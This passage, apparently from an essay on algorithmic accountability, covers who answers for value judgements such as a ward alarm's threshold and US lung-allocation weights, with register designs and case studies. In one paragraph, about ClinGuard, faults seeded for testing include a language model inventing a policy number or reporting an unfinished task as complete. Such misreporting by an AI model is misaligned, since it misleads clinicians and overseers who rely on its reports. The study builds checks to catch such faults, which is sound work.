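5. The authority: a board decision, contract or law gave that person or body the right to decide.

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that a system can be correct in the sense that it follows the rules people set for it, or in the sense that those rules are the right ones. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to check whether the alarm followed its rules, but questioning the rules requires the other three steps. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll asks for information on both how a system worked and how and why people created it. The paper finds gaps between what this requires and the tools developers have.

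A design choice is often hard to trace because nothing connects the records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, such as design notes and risk assessments. The ward alarm's log might be on the supplier's server, while the minutes of the meeting that set the alarm's threshold are in a committee's folder. To link the two, an investigator needs something that appears in both, such as an identifier for the exact software version.

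### Where traces break

Many design choices trace back to a supplier's default, such as the 10% that the engineer copied from an earlier customer. Akgün and Akgün (2026), in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, warn that hospitals without clear rules will let vendors' defaults and clinicians' improvisation shape how they use language models. A default may be sensible, but if nobody at the hospital approved it, the trace leads to a company that may know nothing about the ward.

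Values also stay in code after people have forgotten the reason for them, or when there never was one, as with MedROAD's 0.72. Kroll describes a much costlier example. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried a software routine that kept it balanced on the ground. The routine had no use after lift-off, but the designers left it running in case of a short delay. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight it crashed, along with its backup, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Direct losses were about $370 million. The inquiry traced the failure to the decision to leave the routine running, which nobody had analysed or fully understood, but it did not find anyone with a duty to answer for that decision. Programmers, testers and managers could all have exposed the problem, but nobody held any individual or team directly responsible.

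Some choices are never written down as settings because the model learns them from its training data. Suppose intensive care beds were short in the years covered by the ward alarm's training data, and doctors rarely transferred patients over 85. A patient over 85 who needed intensive care but survived without it would be recorded as not having deteriorated. The model would learn to score similar patients too low, and an investigator looking for the setting responsible would not find one. Kroll observes that when designers leave the details of a rule to a learned system, the rule does not get even the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to the rules they write.

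An update can make a design choice untraceable to anyone who approved it, even when every visible setting stays the same. Suppose the medical director approves a threshold of 10% for version 3.2 of the model, and the supplier later retrains it. If the new version's scores are a fifth too low, a patient whose true risk is 12.5% will score 10%. The alarm now pages a nurse only at a true risk of 12.5% or more, which lowers r from 9 to 7. Nobody has approved the new value of r, and the screen still shows a threshold of 10%.

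Azarang (2026) argues in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that an approval counts only if it covers what was deployed, the approver was entitled to give it, and it came in the right order relative to the evidence. To check this, an investigator has to know exactly what the approver approved. Someone can attach a version number to the wrong file. A hash is safer because it is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so any change to the file changes the code.

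Azarang searched the documentation of 47 platforms that organisations use to release software or run AI models. None recorded, by default, a hash of a system's whole configuration, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and other settings. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 gave the configuration a version number. In the project that prompted the survey, the identity field was empty in all 14 evidence records for one release, and the release label had been wrong 12 times in a row. Azarang also cites a study of nine AI companies and seven hosting services, none of which published enough for an outsider to verify that it was serving the model it had documented. A hospital that rents a language model may therefore not be able to tell which version gave a particular answer.

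A hash is no help if an organisation overwrites the original record, as procurement organisations did when they changed accepted organ offers to refusals.

### What the documentation methods leave out

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template that covers objectives and weights unusually well. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which is its objective. In the template, designers state whether they combined several terms into one objective and how they chose the scaling. For the ward alarm, that means explaining why a death counts the same as a transfer. Designers must also list anything they monitor but left out of the objective, and explain why they left it out. They record later changes in a changelog, with reasons. They also specify in advance which events will reopen the report,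 such as a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that every machine-learning system involves defining what to optimise, so the template also suits ordinary prediction models. Gilbert and colleagues' examples are a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, none of them clinical. The template has a field for the person or organisation deploying the system, but none for who approved each choice or on what authority.

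Under IEEE 7000, a 2021 engineering standard, designers ask the people a system will affect what they value, rank the answers, and turn them into testable requirements. If nurses value uninterrupted care, the ward alarm's designers might set a limit of thirty pages a night. An investigator could trace that limit back to the nurses' concern, but wouldn't learn from it why the designers chose thirty rather than twenty.

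A responsibility matrix lists tasks and assigns people to each. In the common RACI version, one person does the work (responsible), one answers for it (accountable), and others are consulted or informed. The matrix shows who answers for a design choice only if that choice is listed as a task. If the ward alarm's matrix has a row for "install and configure", the person accountable for that task may never have thought about the threshold.

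An assurance case is the same kind of argument as an English safety case, but may cover more than safety. Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing these arguments, has a symbol for the justification of a step, where the reason for a 10% threshold could be recorded. But Azarang cites the computer scientist Rushby's point that software can check only the logic of an assurance case, and the rest requires human experience and insight. The logic can be flawless even if nobody with authority accepted what the 10% threshold implies, that one true case is worth nine false alarms.

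These methods mostly document the system. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends that organisations record the whole process around it, because different people often act at different stages. Those records would include the meeting where the hospital chose a threshold and what staff did after each page.

Some governments and cities publish registers of the algorithms they use, so outsiders can at least learn that a system exists. An entry normally covers a whole tool, so its listed owner may never have considered the threshold. Under a more ambitious proposal, called design publicity, an organisation would publish a system's goal, how the designers made that goal measurable, and how well the system achieves it, with reasons for each choice. Patients could then learn that their hospital accepts up to nine false alarms to catch one true case, and argue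 that it should accept fifteen. Design publicity would not show what happened to a particular patient, so an investigator would still need the log.

### Three clinical proposals

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software its authors built to automate much of this tracing. The software supervises coordination tasks, such as finding a nursing facility for a patient who is ready to leave hospital. A language model drafts each action, and a separate program checks the draft against fixed rules, then approves it, returns it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Each rule has a version number, an accountable owner and a list of approvers. The record of each action contains hashes that tie it to the exact rules in force and to a snapshot of the data the system had at the time. An investigator could start from one blocked referral and find out who approved the rule that blocked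 it.

The reason for a number may be harder to find. ClinGuard links its rules to the guideline clauses behind them, but Wu and colleagues call its confidence cut-off of 0.9 a conservative starting default. A hospital would adjust it during a trial period in which the software takes no action. Before changing a threshold, staff would also have to test which past actions the new value would allow or block. An approver should see these results, but the fields that Wu and colleagues list for a rule do not include the trade-off behind it.

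Each entry in ClinGuard's log contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with enough access could still replace both the log and the tool that verifies it, so Wu and colleagues want hospitals to regularly publish a hash of the latest entry to an outside witness.

Wu and colleagues have tested ClinGuard only on synthetic and past records. They seeded draft actions with five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or an unfinished task reported as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records from a real hospital. These results may overstate how well it would work in practice, because they derived the faults from the software's own rules and not from real incidents. They plan a randomised trial at Duke Health that would measure delays, repeated work and safety, but not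 whether an investigator can find out who answers for a threshold.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, cover the design stage more fully. They propose that an organisation draw up a responsibility matrix at the start of a project, keep files recording the reason for each model change and the developer's signature, and formally authorise each release. The main danger is that a developer may sign for a change that only the hospital had authority to make. Kandikatla and Radeljić report no test of the framework.

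Akgün and Akgün propose that each of six functions must have an owner before a hospital uses a language model. Developers answer for validating the model and managing its updates. Hospitals answer for classifying its outputs by risk, verifying them, detecting harm and keeping an audit trail. Choosing the objective or the threshold is not among the six, so a hospital could assign every function and still have nobody to answer for the 10%. The hospital could easily add that choice as a seventh function. Akgün and Akgün acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework and say it needs testing before hospitals adopt it.

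### A register entry for the ward alarm

A hospital could fill most of these gaps with a register that has one entry for each value judgement in a system. The ward alarm would need about six entries, covering the event it predicts, the time horizon, the weight of a death against a transfer, the treatment of missing data, the threshold and the override rule, but it would not need one for the learning rate.

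To choose the threshold, suppose a large hospital first runs the alarm silently for 100 nights, during which 900 patients deteriorate.

| Threshold | Pages | True cases caught | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 830 | 5,170 | 70 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 620 | 2,380 | 280 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 400 |

Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% catches 120 more patients at the cost of 880 more false alarms, or about seven for each patient. Lowering it again to 5% catches another 210 at the cost of 2,790, or about thirteen each. A hospital that values a true case at nine false alarms should therefore choose 10% from these three. Its register entry might look like this:

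| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Page a nurse when the predicted risk of death or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours reaches 10% |
| Applies to | Version 3.2 of the model, identified by its hash, on adult general wards at night |
| Alternatives rejected | 5%, which costs about 13 false alarms for each extra patient caught; 15%, which misses 120 more patients to avoid 880 false alarms |
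| Implied trade-off | One true case is worth nine false alarms |
| Evidence | Silent test over 100 nights; no trial yet of how often a nurse's visit prevents harm |
| People consulted | Night nurses, the response team, former patients and relatives; most patients preferred 5%, and two nurses preferred 15% |
| Holder | The medical director, by name, and any successor |
| Authority | Board resolution of 8 January 2026; the supplier's contract allows any threshold from 5% to 15% |
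| Approved | 2 March 2026, on condition that the hospital employs one more response nurse at night |
| Review trigger | Twelve months; any change to the model; more than 35 pages a night for two weeks; a request from the nurses' or patients' representatives |
| Who may change it | The medical director; the night manager may pause the alarm for up to 12 hours and must record why; the supplier may not change it |

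The entry includes the views of people who disagreed, so a later reviewer will know that most patients wanted a lower threshold and won't assume they agreed because they were consulted. The approval also depends on staffing. If a finance manager later cuts the extra nurse's post, the approval lapses and the medical director has to decide again. Otherwise, nurses who can answer only twenty pages a night would receive thirty.

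### Tracing one missed patient

In June, a 71-year-old woman on a surgical ward scores 8% at two in the morning. The alarm sends no page, and by five she is in intensive care.

The log records her score, the threshold and the hash of the model. The hash matches the one in the register, so the approval covers the version that scored her. Her family can see from the register entry that the hospital considered a 5% threshold, which would have paged a nurse, and rejected it because of the false alarms. They can also see that the hospital expected to miss about 280 patients in every 100 nights. The medical director approved this on 2 March under the board's resolution. The nurse had no page to answer and the software worked as approved, so the director has to explain to the family why catching 210 more patients was not worth 2,790 more false alarms. If they aren't satisfied, they can ask the patients'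 representatives to call for a review.

Suppose instead that the hash does not match. The supplier retrained the model in May, and the new version's scores are a fifth too low. When engineers run the approved version, 3.2, on the data the alarm had at two o'clock, it gives the woman a score of 10%, which would have paged a nurse. The supplier has to answer for the unapproved update, and the hospital has to explain why it didn't notice. In both cases the screen showed a score of 8% and a threshold of 10%, so without the hash an inquiry could easily have blamed the medical director for a decision the director never made.

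### Paperwork without power

A nurse could reasonably object that hospitals already have enough forms and that another register would change nothing. Kroll accepts that records do little for accountability if people ignore them. A register entry supplies only the explanation; questioning and judgement are separate phases, as Cranefield and Oren (2026) point out in *Designing for Accountable Agents*.

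Cranefield and Oren also cite a distinction between auditing, which checks accounts against clear standards, and political accountability, in which people may disagree about the standards themselves. An auditor could confirm that every field in the ward alarm's entry is complete. Whether nine is the right number is a political question in this sense, so the entry needs readers who are entitled to dispute that number.

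Akgün and Akgün call an oversight measure an "epistemic placebo" if it creates a documented appearance of compliance but lacks a competent reviewer, a defined process, enforceable consequences or an auditable record. By that definition, the ward alarm's register would be a placebo if the director could ignore requests for a review without consequence. To prevent that, the board would need the power to order the review itself or give the decision to someone else.

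Record-keeping can also do harm. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist it, and they warn that records kept for accountability often contain information about the people who use a system. The hospital needs its override log to improve the alarm, but a manager could use the same log to discipline nurses, who might then stop overriding. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change. A medical director who answers for a poor threshold might leave it alone because changing it requires a signature. The twelve-month review reduces this temptation because keeping the threshold then requires a signature too.

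### Trade secrets

A supplier may object that a register would expose its trade secrets. But secrecy has drawbacks for patients. Kroll points out in *Accountable Algorithms* that people who suspect an automated process went wrong have little recourse when the algorithm or its inputs are secret. The conflict is mostly avoidable here, because a competitor could not rebuild the model from the ward alarm's entry, which contains a threshold the hospital chose, results from its own patients and the approver's name.

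Publishing the source code would not be enough to trace a design choice to whoever answers for it. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery. Anyone can read its simple rule, but the operator could run the draw millions of times and announce whichever result suited a friend. Similarly, the ward alarm's code could be public without outsiders knowing which version ran on the night in question or who had approved its threshold.

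The conflict is sharper when the secret is a value judgement, such as the weight the supplier's model gives to a death relative to a transfer. The hospital could ask an independent auditor to inspect the weight in confidence. It could also measure how the alarm performs for the two groups of patients, which doesn't require the supplier's formula.

### When nobody set the trade-off

Measurement is also the best answer to the objection that a learned model may contain trade-offs nobody chose. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, explains that when people can't understand a model, it is harder for them to assess whether its criteria will work in unusual cases, and harder for data scientists to communicate with subject experts. A medical director can approve the model's measured behaviour even if the software contains no explicit weight to approve, provided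 there is an alternative to compare that behaviour with.

Suppose that 100 of the 900 patients who deteriorated in the silent test died on the ward, and the other 800 went to intensive care. At a threshold of 10%, the alarm caught 40 of the deaths and 580 of the transfers. The model learned to predict transfers better because they were much more common in the training data, not because anyone decided that deaths should be harder to catch. The developers then train a second model in which each death counts ten times as much as a transfer, and set its threshold so that it sends 3,000 pages, as the first did.

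| Model | Deaths caught | Transfers caught | All cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 of 100 | 580 of 800 | 620 |
| Deaths count ten times | 60 of 100 | 540 of 800 | 600 |

The second model catches 20 more deaths and 40 fewer transfers. If the director keeps the first, the hospital is in effect judging that catching a death is worth less than catching two transfers. A director who thinks a death matters ten times as much as a transfer should choose the second, even though it catches fewer patients overall. The register entry would include both sets of results, the director's reason and the hash of the chosen model. After any update, the hospital would repeat the measurement and ask for new approval if the results had moved outside agreed limits.

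The same approach could work for a language model that advises on urgency. Testers could give it the same written dilemmas many times, as Chandak and colleagues did, and show the holder how often it favours each option.

Such an approval covers only the kinds of patients in the test, so a hospital that opens a dialysis ward should measure the alarm again there. The test can also be wrong in the same way as the model. If doctors rarely transfer patients over 85 to intensive care, many who needed it will appear in the records as patients who never deteriorated, and the alarm's failure to page a nurse will look correct. To find that error, the hospital would need clinicians to read a sample of older patients' notes and judge who should have gone to intensive care.

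## Who should hold the authority?

In the register entry above, the hospital's board gave the medical director authority over the ward alarm's threshold. The board could have left the threshold to the developer or followed the advice of a clinical body, such as a medical college. A government could also have taken the decision away from hospitals and given it to a public authority. The hospital is usually the best choice for an alarm that affects only its own wards. A public authority is better for donated organs and ambulances, because the patients who lose out may be in another hospital or town.

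### Four candidates

Whoever holds the authority should know how the choice affects patients and be able to change it. They should not profit from choosing badly, and the people affected should have reason to accept their decision even when they dislike it.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to change the setting | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model but not the ward | Complete, unless a contract or regulator limits it | Weak, since it sells the system | Weak |
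| Hospital | Knows its staff and patients but often not the model | Usually has it for thresholds and override rules, seldom for objectives | Mixed, since it pays the staff who respond | Fair, if staff and patients take part |
| Clinical body | Knows the disease and the evidence | Often can only recommend | Mixed, since members' own patients may compete | Strong among clinicians, weaker among patients |
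| Public authority | Relies on advisers | Depends on the law | No product to sell, but has budgets and lawsuits to worry about | Strongest, if it consults people and answers them |

Developers have a good claim to the choices that only they can make. The ward alarm's supplier can retrain the model to count one death as equal to ten transfers, and few hospitals could do that themselves. But the supplier can train several versions, publish how each performs and let the hospital decide which is right. The hospital then answers for that decision, while the supplier remains responsible for the accuracy of the published results.

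Hospitals know how many nurses work at night, but they also pay those nurses, so they have a financial reason to prefer an alarm that sounds less often. They can also divide the authority among too many people. *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes guidance from the American Medical Association that begins with executive accountability. The guidance lists eight executives who are often involved, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel, supported by advisory councils and front-line specialists. This is a sensible way to gather knowledge, but a nurse who wants to question the threshold still needs to know which of the eight to ask.

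A clinical body, like the committee that sorts England's ambulance codes, knows far more about asthma attacks than a minister does, so it is qualified to predict what a rule will do. That expertise doesn't settle how to weigh the results, since patients and professionals can disagree widely about false alarms, as the bowel-scan study found. Members may also have a stake in the rules because their own patients are affected, as on the UK committee where each transplant centre has votes on the rules for sharing livers.

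A public authority can consider patients in every hospital at once, but a single setting may suit few hospitals, as the results for Epic's newer sepsis model suggest. The authority could instead set a permitted range for how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient, and let each hospital choose within it.

The best holder therefore depends on the kind of choice and on where its losers are.

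| Choice | Ward alarm | Donor organs |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hospital chooses among versions the developer offers | Public authority, after public consultation |
| Weights and threshold | Hospital, after consulting nurses and patients | Public authority, advised by a clinical body |
| Override rule | Hospital writes it; staff apply it | Public authority writes it; the transplant centre applies it |

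Override rules need two levels of authority, one to write the rule and one to apply it. A committee can't be convened at the bedside, so someone there has to apply the rule. That person shouldn't also write it, because a surgeon could then define "medically unsuitable" to fit a patient they already wanted to skip.

### Setting the weights for donor lungs

The United States chose its current lung allocation weights largely in public. The score is a published formula, although researchers used machine learning to explore possible weights. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing for the OPTN's board, explains how the OPTN's lung committee arrived at the weights.

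The old rules sorted patients into 36 groups and ranked them within each group. A sicker patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not overtake a healthier one at 249, because the boundary was at 250. Analysts calculated that, for lungs from adult donors, these rules implied a weight of 81% for proximity, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. The OPTN had never looked at its rules this way.

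It then invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the factors two at a time, and calculated weights from the answers. Only 196 people took part. They generally gave high priority to children, to survival before and after transplant, and to patients whose biology makes them hard to match. Efficient placement ranked lower, except among people associated with procurement organisations, who have to arrange the journeys. That difference is a good reason not to let one professional group set the weights alone.

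The committee's weights took effect in March 2023. In November 2025 the board voted to change them, and the new weights took effect in May 2026.

| Factor | Maximum points from March 2023 | Maximum points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
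| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor | 10 | 15 |

Respondents had wanted about a quarter of the points to go to each kind of survival, 20% to children and 10% to efficiency, and the committee agreed. They also wanted about 12% to go to people who had donated an organ, but the committee gave 5%, explaining that such patients very rarely need a lung and that a higher weight would take points from everyone else. The comparison for biology is unclear because Miller and Alcorn put the respondents' weight at about 40%, but the other preferences they report already add up to about 92%.

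The committee chose to give equal weight to survival before and after transplant because its analysis showed that this produced the best combined survival. The previous formula had counted survival on the waiting list twice as heavily. In simulations that gave efficiency 10% of the weight, keeping that ratio led to 231 deaths on the list, compared with 260 under equal weights and 435 under the old rules. Equal weights did slightly better after surgery, with 23.44% of recipients dying within two years instead of 23.71%. Some commenters objected that doctors can predict survival on the list more reliably than survival after a transplant.

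### The blood type error

Type O lungs suit patients of any blood type, but type O patients can normally receive only type O lungs, so the score gives them extra points. The simulations behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types, an error that emerged in July 2023, four months after the launch. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* explains that the live system screened correctly. So the danger was that type O patients would get too few lungs, rather than lungs of the wrong type. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that lung transplants rose by 11.2% in the policy's first six months, while those for type O patients fell from 646 to 601.

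OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) reports that public consultation on a correction ran from 24 August to 7 September. The board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. The UK took almost three years to correct its liver score after a similar warning. But moving quickly had a drawback. ISHLT, the international society for heart and lung transplantation, warned that giving type O patients the full five points might favour them too much, and asked for updated modelling.

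The board's correction changed the scale that converts each blood type into points but left the weight for blood type at 5%, so a patient who checked only the published weights would not have noticed the change. Whoever holds the authority needs it over the scales as well as the weights.

### An emergency change in 2025

The board changed the score again because procurement organisations were skipping too many patients on the match run. HRSA had found that skipping rose after the new lung score began, and the board asked the lung committee for ways to simplify allocation. OPTN (2025) records the committee's discussion on 17 November. Members noted that skipping had recently declined without any change to the score, and they worried about children and about short patients, who are disproportionately women. Twelve members voted to keep the score unchanged while they monitored the trend. As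 a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, nine chose a 15% weight for efficiency with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained.

OPTN reports that the board adopted the fallback three days later, by 30 votes to 2. Directors discussed whether the decline in skipping would last once officials stopped watching so closely. The patient groups were right that the board overrode the committee's main recommendation, but it adopted the option the committee considered least harmful.

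The published change from 10% to 15% greatly understates the effect on some patients. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas, which can be applied to two hypothetical adults who differ only in distance and urgency. One is 40 nautical miles from the donor and, without a transplant, would be expected to live for 300 of the next 365 days. The other is sicker but 800 nautical miles away.

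| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency points at 40 nautical miles | 9.99 | 14.76 |
| Efficiency points at 800 nautical miles | 7.69 | 6.75 |
| Nearer patient's advantage | 2.30 | 8.01 |
| Distant patient ranks first if expected to live | Less than about 208 days | Less than about 105 days |

The nearer patient now ranks ahead of a distant patient expected to live 150 days, who would have ranked first under the old score. Raising the weight to 15% on the old scales would have increased the nearer patient's advantage to only about 3.5 points. The rest of the increase comes from the steeper scale.

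It is uncertain whether this option will lead to more deaths on the list. The simulations showed a slight increase, within the margin of error. An HRSA representative expected useful data within about two months of a change. But a representative of the national transplant registry replied that deaths on the list are too few to show a clear effect quickly, and that patients who wait longer may be much sicker by the time they have surgery.

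### An unanswered letter

The Lung Transplant Foundation wrote to HRSA and the OPTN on 24 February 2026, with the support of 17 other patient groups. It questioned the evidence and the treatment of the committee's advice, and asked when the change would take effect and whether the public could comment. The foundation later said it had received an acknowledgement but no answer, so it resubmitted the letter through the OPTN's formal channel for critical comments.

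The change took effect on 7 May, before public comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that nearly 350 people used its platform to comment before the 3 July deadline. ISHLT argued that the OPTN had not shown that the old weights caused skipping or that the new ones would reduce it. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that waiting nearly six months to launch the change does not suggest an emergency. Sinha wanted the change reversed, but suggested that if the board kept the 15%, it should take the points from children, who would still have a very large advantage with 15 points instead of 20. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

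The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a well-known test for decisions like this, which they call accountability for reasonableness. They developed it for health insurers and public bodies that must limit care when people disagree about what is fair. It has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the decision and its reasons are public.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs within limited resources.
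- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the other three conditions are met.

The 2021 process did well on the first three. The OPTN published its simulations and reasons, and a review board could adjust a patient's score, though not the efficiency points. The 2025 change did less well. The board met in public and published its formulas, but the people affected could comment only after the change was in force. HRSA's representative told the committee that skipping patients exposes the OPTN to lawsuits, which divert money from patients. This argument is hard to classify, because fair-minded people could accept the cost to patients as relevant but would probably reject protecting the organisation as an aim in itself.

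Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet, because HRSA oversees the OPTN and had also pressed for action on skipping. A public authority is more independent than a vendor, but someone outside it must still be able to demand an answer. Meeting all four conditions would not have determined the right weight for distance, since two boards could follow the same fair process and one choose 10% and the other 15%.

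### Asking participants what to maximise

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose a way to let the people affected help set the objective itself. Designers usually ask participants how much they value each item, then maximise the total benefit. Shirali and colleagues would also ask how much they care about other goals, such as equality. In their main example, each person's value is

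value = own benefit − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far others are behind),

where α and β are that person's own weights for the two kinds of inequality, averaged over the other participants. The system then maximises the sum of these values.

Suppose two patients share ten hours of physiotherapy. Ana gains 1 unit of benefit an hour and Ben gains 0.9. A system that maximises total benefit gives Ana all ten hours, for a total of 10 units. If both patients have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, the best division gives Ana about 4.7 hours and Ben about 5.3, and each gains about 4.7 units. Total benefit falls by only about 5%, to 9.5. Judged by what the patients said they care about, the result improves from 5 to 9.5 because the first division left them so unequal, but Ana loses more than half her benefit.

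Shirali and colleagues prove that, in their model, the proportional loss of total benefit grows at most in line with people's aversion to inequality, regardless of the number of participants. But the worst loss to a single person can grow with that number. In organ allocation, that loss could be a life, so a small average loss would not be enough to justify the method.

Asking participants also leaves the designer to decide which goals to offer, whom to ask, and whether to give everyone's answer equal weight. Participants may misstate their preferences to get more for themselves, a problem that Shirali and colleagues discuss. Lung patients who live far from most donors, for example, would have a reason to say that distance shouldn't matter. Asking participants can therefore inform the holder of an objective, but someone still has to answer for how the question was asked.

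### Can one holder answer for what dozens decided?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The blood type error shows this problem. Modellers ran simulations without the screening, the committee relied on the results, and the board considered a policy based on them. It would be unfair to blame one person for the whole error.

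The holder has a duty to explain the choice and put it right, but doesn't have to take all the blame. A medical director can meet this duty for the ward alarm without having written any of the code, as long as the engineers must answer the director's questions and the director can suspend the alarm if they don't. Without those powers, the director would be like the nurse who gets blamed for a threshold she can't change.

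Committees bring more knowledge and more points of view to a decision, but they make it easier for each member to avoid answering for it. The OPTN's summary of the November meeting lists the directors who attended and the total votes, but not how each director voted. In a good arrangement, the committee would decide and publish each member's vote and the reasons, including the minority's, and a named chair would answer questions about them. A chair who voted against the decision should still explain it, and the record would show who was in favour.

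British finance and nuclear safety each have a version of the holder. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This test protects a manager who made a careful decision that turned out badly. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many had trouble using their accounts. The regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly. A hospital executive who accepts a vendor's threshold without question is in a similar position.

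An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended in 2003 that every nuclear plant operator have a "design authority", a formally designated group within the organisation that understands why the plant is designed as it is and approves any changes. The group can rely on outside "responsible designers", such as the reactor's maker, for detailed knowledge, but it keeps overall responsibility. Hospitals could divide the work with their software suppliers in the same way, and small hospitals without enough experts could share a group. England's clinical safety officers could belong to these groups, although their present duties cover hazards rather than trade-offs.

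The nuclear model is mainly a way to preserve knowledge. It would have helped with MedROAD's unexplained threshold of 0.72, because someone would have had to know where the number came from. It helps less with deciding how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid missing one patient.

### Does naming people change what they do?

The evidence comes mostly from outside medicine, and it is mixed. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, most firms said it had improved behaviour, but firms have an incentive to say this to their regulator.

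Auditing provides better comparisons. In about 2009, Britain began to require the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report personally. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality then improved by several measures and that fees rose. When American regulators made firms disclose the partner's name on a separate form, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) found little sign of improvement. This may be because signing a report makes a person think about it more carefully than being named on a form does, but that is only a guess, since the two countries also differed in other ways.

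Naming the holder can also lead them to avoid risk at others' expense. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that healthier patients then made up a larger share of those having the operation, and that outcomes for sicker patients got worse. A medical director whom the public judges only by the patients an alarm misses could respond similarly by lowering its threshold until nurses are too busy answering alarms to care for other patients. Reviewers should therefore consider the reasons and evidence available when the holder made the choice, as well as its results.

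### Explanations that show who gains and who loses

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments usually explain algorithms in ways that don't help the public hold anyone responsible. One common method is to tell a person what would have changed the result, such as having more money in the bank. This may help the person, but it makes the result look like their own fault and leaves the system's rules unquestioned. Another is to publish technical details, which gives more power to the experts who can interpret them.

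Pamuk would instead have the officials who buy and use a system justify the whole of it, though its designers might also have to justify some choices. Officials would explain what the system optimises and why, how well its designers achieved that aim, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The public would judge the answers by political standards of fairness as well as legal ones. For lungs, officials would need to tell a patient why a shorter journey can now outweigh a difference of about 195 days in how long two patients would live without a transplant, and who is likely to lose a transplant as a result. The Lung Transplant Foundation's letter asked for a similar explanation.

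Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers' grades in 2020, after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It did not use machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, so people could connect that aim to the students who had lost out. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

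For Pamuk, this shows how a system-level explanation can establish a clear chain of responsibility, but it also shows how the chain can stop too early. By Pamuk's account, the regulator had followed the education secretary's instructions, yet the secretary stayed in office for another year. If a hospital's board tells the medical director to choose a threshold that needs no extra nurses, and patients die, the director may be the one who resigns. The register should therefore record instructions and budget limits from above and name whoever imposed them.

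People may also judge a design choice more strictly once they can see who made it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about sacrificing one person to save several from a runaway mine train. Participants judged a repairman and a repair robot about equally. But when they were told that company engineers had programmed the robot, they relied much more on moral rules, whether they were judging the robot or the engineers.

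The result concerns a mine train and may not apply to a hospital ward. If it does, the public may accept "the alarm didn't go off" more readily than "the director decided not to send a nurse to patients below 10%", although both describe the same event. Hospitals would then have a reason to hide the director's name, and a named director would be easier to blame. When a hospital names the person who holds this authority, it should also publish how many patients each alternative threshold would have missed, so that people can compare the director's choice with the other options.
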